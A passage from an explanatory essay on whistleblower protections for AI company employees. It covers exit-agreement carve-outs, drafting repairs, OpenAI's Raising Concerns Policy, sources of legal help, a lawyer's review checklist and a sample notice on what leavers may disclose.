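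The Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, said in a memo of 26 August that she had asked the Board to overrule McLaren Macomb in the Valley Radiology case, according to Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb*. The Board doesn't appear to have done so yet, but anyone relying on McLaren Macomb should check.

In a brief written on the general counsel's behalf in the Honeywell case, Brinker argues that McLaren Macomb should be overruled. Brinker's reasons are that severance agreements let both sides settle disputes privately, and that the decision treats broad or ambiguous wording as if the employee had explicitly given up her rights. Under Brinker's proposed test, an agreement would be unlawful only if it explicitly waived those rights and the waiver wasn't narrowly tailored.

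Companies have a fair complaint about the current rule, since almost any clause looks ambiguous to someone determined to misread it. But the proposed test would give companies a reason to write vague clauses. A company could break the law by plainly banning staff from discussing their pay, yet might stay within it by banning "harmful statements" instead, even if its staff kept equally quiet.

McLaren Macomb is of limited use to AI staff, even if it survives. The Act excludes supervisors and executives, so a researcher who manages a team may have no protection. The Act also covers working conditions rather than dangers to the public, so Ines could rely on it to discuss her severance terms with colleagues, but not to report that a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

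### What an explicit exception can still do

An exception can help the person who signed an agreement even if it doesn't make the agreement lawful. Honeywell's savings clause didn't make its confidentiality terms lawful, but a former employee who wrote to a government agency about a possible crime could still cite the clause if Honeywell sued her.

The strongest reason to keep an explicit carve-out, even if few people understand it, is that a former employee can cite it in a dispute. Ruth's repaired clause names members of Congress and their staff. If the company takes her to arbitration over a letter to her senator, she can show it to the arbitrator. Martin would have to argue about the meaning of "authority" in SB 53, and he would probably have to pay a lawyer by the hour to help him.

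The clause also helps before anyone speaks, because Ruth's lawyer can read it in a few minutes and give her a definite answer. That should make the advice cheaper and more reassuring. If an executive wants to send her a threatening letter, the company's lawyers will read the clause too, and he may drop the idea once they tell him that the contract expressly allows what she did.

The lease experiments suggest that clear wording can also help people who never see a lawyer. When the landlord accepted liability in the lease, only 2% of tenants would have paid for the repair themselves, compared with 16% when the lease didn't mention liability. A true statement of people's rights in the contract made at least as much difference as a false one.

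An exit agreement is harder to read than that lease because it contains a broad ban and a carve-out that seem to contradict each other. Ines might read "Employee shall not disclose any confidential information" on page two and never reach the exception on page nine. If she does reach it, wording such as "you may send test results to the California attorney general" would help her far more than "disclosures protected by law".

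## Making an exception usable by the person who signs

Ines can't use an exception she never finds or doesn't understand. A drafter could address both problems with eight repairs, ordered roughly from least to most expensive for the company.

### Where the exception goes and what it overrides

The first fix is to move the exception from page nine to page two, directly under the ban on disclosure and in the same size of type, so that Ines sees it when she reads the ban. This takes the company almost no work. But a long agreement may restrict her in three or four places, and copies of the exception in each place may end up slightly different. It's safer to print the exception once in full and put "Section 2 allows some disclosures despite this ban" under the other restrictions.

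The exception should override every other agreement. Ines signed one contract when she joined, another for her equity and a third when she left, perhaps with two different companies, and she can't tell which one takes precedence. The clause should list these contracts by date, and the company that holds her equity should sign it too. It should also say that no later agreement narrows the exception unless that agreement mentions it. The company's lawyers will have to read the old contracts before overriding them. If they find a restriction the company can't give up, such as a government rule on classified information, they should name it.

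### Recipients and examples

If the clause names the recipients, Martin doesn't have to argue about whether a Senate aide is an "authority". Including their contact details helps even more, so that Ines doesn't send a result about biological weapons to a general enquiries address. The company has to keep the list up to date and should add a general category in case an agency closes or changes its name. The larger drawback for the company is that more people may report it. Few companies would object to that in public, but it may explain why some prefer vague clauses.

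The fourth repair is to give examples of what Ines may and may not say. They work best as pairs of borderline cases, one allowed and one prohibited. She may send the attorney general a confidential result showing that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but she may not post the test's questions and answers online. An example such as "you may not sell our source code" doesn't help her, because she already knows that.

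If the exception includes examples, the company has to decide hard cases in advance, and each example is a concession that a former employee can quote in a dispute. The company's safety and legal teams may also disagree about what the exception covers, and they should find that out while drafting the agreement rather than after someone has spoken.

### Mistakes

SB 53 allows for a reasonable mistake about the danger, but not about who may receive the report. A contract can cover both mistakes by protecting anyone who reasonably believes that her disclosure fits the exception. The company then couldn't use the contract against Martin for telling the aide, even if a court later decided that an aide wasn't an "authority". But the company would also have to accept some disclosures that fall outside the exception.

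People also make mistakes that no belief can excuse. Suppose Ines sends the attorney general the right test result but attaches a file that contains a password. The company should be able to ask her to help get the file deleted, or go to court to stop it from spreading, but it doesn't need to take back her severance and equity as well.

Limiting the penalty may reassure her more than any improvement in the wording. With $400,000 at stake, her expected loss from enforcement was $12,000. If the agreement capped what she could owe for an honest mistake at $10,000, her expected loss at the same odds would be $300, even without legal advice. She might still have to pay her own lawyer if the company sued.

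The limit takes away some of the company's power to deter carelessness, and the company could fairly refuse it for reckless behaviour or a leak of model weights. But harsh penalties can also hurt the company. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed around 1 October, said she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). OpenAI says each of the three broke its rules more than once. If Wang's account is complete, though, her former colleagues now have a reason to hide their own mistakes, and a company can do less about a mistake it learns of late.

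### Keeping the agreement and getting advice

The company should send a copy of everything Ines has signed to her personal email address before she loses access to her work account. She should also be free to show it to anyone. If a secrecy clause has an exception only for lawyers, she still won't know whether she can show the agreement to a union official, a new employer or the attorney general. The main drawback for the company is that the next person to leave can see what Ines got, but the company could address this by letting her share everything except the amount.

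The last repair is to give departing employees time and money for independent legal advice. American companies already have to give people aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider a release of age-discrimination claims, and another seven to change their minds. Giving everyone the same period would add little work. If a company also paid each person's lawyer up to $3,000, and 200 people left in a year, it would spend at most $600,000. It should pay whether or not the person signs, so that the lawyer's fee doesn't become another reason to sign.

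Paying for a lawyer may not be enough. Anthropic paid for Neel Nanda's, but Nanda still didn't push back on the non-disparagement clause. The offer should therefore say that the money covers advice on both the severance and what the person may say after leaving.

### OpenAI's policy, from three pages to thirteen

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy is an internal policy rather than an exit agreement, but it also has to explain to staff who aren't lawyers what they can report. The version OpenAI published in October 2024 has three pages, and the January 2026 version has thirteen, though the last four contain extra terms for particular countries.

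In 2024 the policy's entry on AI safety covered only breaches of law, regulation or company policy. A complaint about a launch that broke no rule would have gone to "the appropriate teams" responsible for the subject, who might well be the people who had approved the launch. In 2026 OpenAI made AI safety concerns a separate category, with seven examples:

- breaches of the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework
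- harmful answers from a model, for example because they are biased or misleading
- features that people could use to commit fraud, spread false information or invade someone's privacy
- holes in the launch process, in alignment work or in red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults
- weak safeguards against dangers the company already knows about
- new risks that appear as models become more capable
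- poor monitoring, data governance or safety rules for a rollout

If Ruth worked at OpenAI, she would immediately recognise the shortened testing in the fourth example. Under the 2024 policy, she would first have had to find a rule that her manager had broken.

OpenAI lists response times only under "Misconduct". It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. For some complaints, such as retaliation, it may check on the person 30 to 45 days after closing the case. The part on AI safety concerns has no deadlines, and OpenAI says there that the review is not a formal investigation.

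The policy also counts an intentional breach of OpenAI's AI safety policies as misconduct. So Ruth might get an answer within 30 days if she accused her manager of deliberately breaking the testing rules, but wait indefinitely if she said only that the testing seemed too short. OpenAI could reasonably say that it can't always answer a hard technical question in a month, but it could still acknowledge the question within two days. Ganz and Koch argue that without deadlines, people tend to assume nothing will happen, and that this assumption is what mainly deters whistleblowers.

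In a preliminary assessment on 27 January 2026, AIWI found that OpenAI had "significantly or partially addressed" 8 of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It didn't say how many of the eight were only partially addressed. AIWI praised the separate safety category, the new deadlines and the larger role for the Compliance team. Under the 2024 policy the legal team had handled many reports, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had called this a major conflict of interest because the same lawyers would defend the company. AIWI had sent OpenAI its criticisms, but OpenAI said it was already revising the policy, so it's hard to know how much the criticisms influenced the changes.

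AIWI still doubted whether staff could enforce the promises against retaliation and whether Compliance was really independent of executives. It found no way to appeal. Only the appendix for the European Union requires a person's consent before OpenAI shares their identity more widely. AIWI promised a fuller evaluation but doesn't seem to have published one, so the 8 out of 13 still rests on a first reading of the policy and isn't evidence of how OpenAI treats people who use it.

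In 2024 OpenAI promised to protect people who raised a concern in good faith "even if the concern later turns out to be unsubstantiated". The longer 2026 version drops that wording and defines good faith as a reasonable belief. This may well give the same protection, but a nervous employee would find the old wording much more comforting.

The thirteen-page policy also didn't make clear what staff could tell an outside evaluator. It lets them report to an "outside authority" and treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. METR isn't obviously an authority, and talking to it was part of Tomek Korbak's job. Koch points out that Sam Altman had called giving evaluators "employee-like access" "a great idea" about three weeks before OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues. The three said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News'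 *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). An example in the policy of what staff could tell METR, and another of what they couldn't, might have prevented the dispute or at least made it easier to judge.

### Why a policy may not create a contractual right

A contract is an exchange of promises that neither side can normally change alone, whereas a company usually writes its own policies and can rewrite them without staff agreement. AIWI explains that an internal policy gives staff enforceable rights only if it grants them explicitly and nothing in their employment contracts cancels it. Most American technology companies employ people "at will", meaning either side can end the job at any time for almost any reason, and their contracts typically preserve that freedom.

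Employees in California might still argue that a company's policy is an implied term of employment, since courts there sometimes treat policies that way, but a signed at-will contract makes that argument much harder. The state's Supreme Court also ruled in 2000 that an employer can end an indefinite policy after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and leaves vested benefits alone.

People who leave may also be unable to rely on promises in a company's policy. Many exit agreements say that the document is the entire agreement between the two sides, and a company could argue that this excludes those promises. OpenAI's policy generally doesn't cover former employees anyway. Yet in announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures". Former staff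 are therefore restricted by contract, while the most detailed explanation of what they may report is in a policy written for other people.

Their contracts may be better than that suggests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that its confidentiality clauses have carve-outs for reports inside the company and to regulators, but it hasn't published the wording.

A policy is still worth having because, if OpenAI sued someone for doing what its policy allowed, she could show the policy to the arbitrator and to the newspapers. But a departing employee should ask the company to attach a dated copy to her exit agreement and add a sentence such as "The promises in the attached policy are part of this agreement, apply to Employee after she leaves, and continue even if the Company changes the policy."

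### Help before deciding

Ines wants to know whether the test result is as dangerous as she thinks, and whether her agreement lets her report it. Different people can answer these two questions.

A specialist lawyer can answer the second. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* lists three organisations that offer free legal advice before a person discloses anything: LASST, Psst.org and The Signals Network. Legal privilege covers these conversations, so a court normally can't force the lawyer to reveal them. All three can also help with legal costs, which commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000 in a retaliation case, but they choose their cases. Psst.org and The Signals Network work internationally and can pay living expenses, while LASST deals only with American legal issues and doesn't pay them. In Britain, the charity Protect advises on about 3,000 cases a year but isn't a law firm.

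It's best to see a lawyer before telling anyone, even a manager. AIWI warns that people who report only inside their company get no protection under the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the SEC's whistleblower awards. If Ines told her manager first and the company dismissed her before she wrote to the SEC, she might lose her claim under that law.

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) adds that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. That figure is less alarming given that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had also reported internally first, and that a company can't punish a whistleblower it doesn't know about.

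For the first question, Ines could try AIWI's *Third Opinion*, a free service that puts anonymous questions to independent experts. She would leave out the company and the result, and ask something like "When should a lab publish a finding that its model gives dangerous biological advice?" AIWI's staff would help her refine the question and find experts, then pass on their answers through an anonymous tool.

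Answers can take weeks, and AIWI doesn't guarantee that it can find an expert or that the expert will be right. The experts must never advise anyone to break a contract. Since Ines can't share confidential information, the experts may miss the detail that matters most. If only five people know about the result, one of them might recognise even a carefully worded question.

An expert's answer could later help Ines show that her belief was reasonable. But AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity, so she would have to keep her own copy, which could identify her if someone found it.

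Third Opinion doesn't provide legal support, and AIWI warns people who ask for help finding an organisation that their conversations with it aren't privileged. According to AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, if Ines is still worried after hearing from the experts, AIWI can connect her with lawyers she can speak to under privilege and introduce the same experts to them. The introductions are useful because most whistleblower organisations know little about AI.

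Insiders who don't want to act alone can leave a concern in Psst's online "safe" and ask its lawyers to act only if somebody else raises something similar, according to TIME. If both people agree, Psst puts them in touch. Ines might wait a long time for a match, though, and the company has already released the model.

A drafter can make this help easier to use by letting Ines show confidential information to any lawyer who advises her, including one at a non-profit. She may also want a sentence saying she can contact support organisations, because some companies dislike these groups. The Information reported that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

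### A short rule or a long explanation

A short exception such as "you may report any serious danger to any government body" covers cases nobody thought of, but a cautious person may not believe it means what it says. Ines might wonder whether "any serious danger" includes a test result marked confidential, and an example would settle that.

But she may also read the examples as a complete list. None of OpenAI's seven examples mentions misleading an outside evaluator, so someone worried about that might give up, even though the general definition covers any good-faith concern that a product could cause harm. Courts sometimes make a similar mistake by interpreting a general phrase as covering only things that resemble the examples beside it.

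The best compromise is probably a broad rule followed by a few examples and a statement that the examples don't limit the rule. At least one example should be very different from the others, so that readers don't see a pattern that isn't there. A company could also give the draft to ten employees and ask them to sort six sample disclosures into allowed and forbidden. If four of them get the same one wrong, the draft needs revision. The company could run this test in an afternoon and would learn more from it than from another round of comments from its lawyers.

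### A review procedure for a leaver's lawyer

1. Collect the joining agreement, equity papers, exit agreement, any settlement and every policy they mention. Ask the company for whatever is missing.
2. Write down the deadlines for signing, for changing her mind and for keeping her equity. Ask for more time in writing.
3. Ask what she might want to say over the next five years, and to whom. Turn her answers into four or five specific sentences.
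4. Test each sentence against every restriction and then every exception. Mark it allowed, doubtful or forbidden.
5. For each doubtful sentence, find the word that causes the doubt and propose a clearer one. Ask for general wording, so that the company doesn't learn what she plans to say.
6. Check that she can truthfully sign every statement of fact, especially about complaints she has made and documents she has returned.
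7. Add up what she could lose after an honest mistake, including equity and the company's legal fees. Ask for a limit.
8. Ask whether she is a contractor, has a security clearance or depends on a work visa. Each can change her rights or the risk she faces.
9. Ask the company to put any policy she relies on into the contract.
10. Compare signing with refusing. Her confidentiality duties from when she joined will probably continue either way.
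11. Give her one page in plain English on what she may say, what she may not, and when to call first.

### A sample notice

A company that had adopted the eight repairs, along with exceptions like Ruth's for government reports and public warnings, could put a notice like this on the first page of its exit agreement:

> **What you may say after you leave**
>
> This notice is part of your agreement. If it conflicts with anything else you have signed with us or our affiliates, whichever gives you more freedom to speak applies. You may tell any government body, legislator or legislator's staff about anything you reasonably believe may be illegal or a substantial danger to the public. You don't have to ask or tell us. You may also criticise us in public. Before you publish confidential information about a danger, Section 3 normally requires you to report it and wait 30 days. For example, you may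 send the California attorney general a confidential test result showing that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. You may tell a senator's aide that we skipped a safety test, even if skipping it was legal, and you may tell a reporter that you think we mistreat our staff. You may not post the questions and answers from the biological test online, or send model weights or passwords to anyone, including the government. You may not give a reporter a confidential test result the day you find it, unless you reasonably believe that waiting could cause serious harm. These are only examples, and anything else that fits the rules above is also allowed. If you make an honest mistake while trying to follow these rules, we may ask you to help correct it, or ask a court to stop the information spreading. We will not take back your severance or equity or make you pay our legal fees, and you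 will never owe us more than $10,000. This protection does not cover reckless behaviour or the release of model weights. You may keep this agreement and show it to anyone. You have 21 days to decide whether to sign. We will pay a lawyer you choose up to $3,000 to advise you, even if you don't sign, and you may show that lawyer any confidential information needed for the advice.
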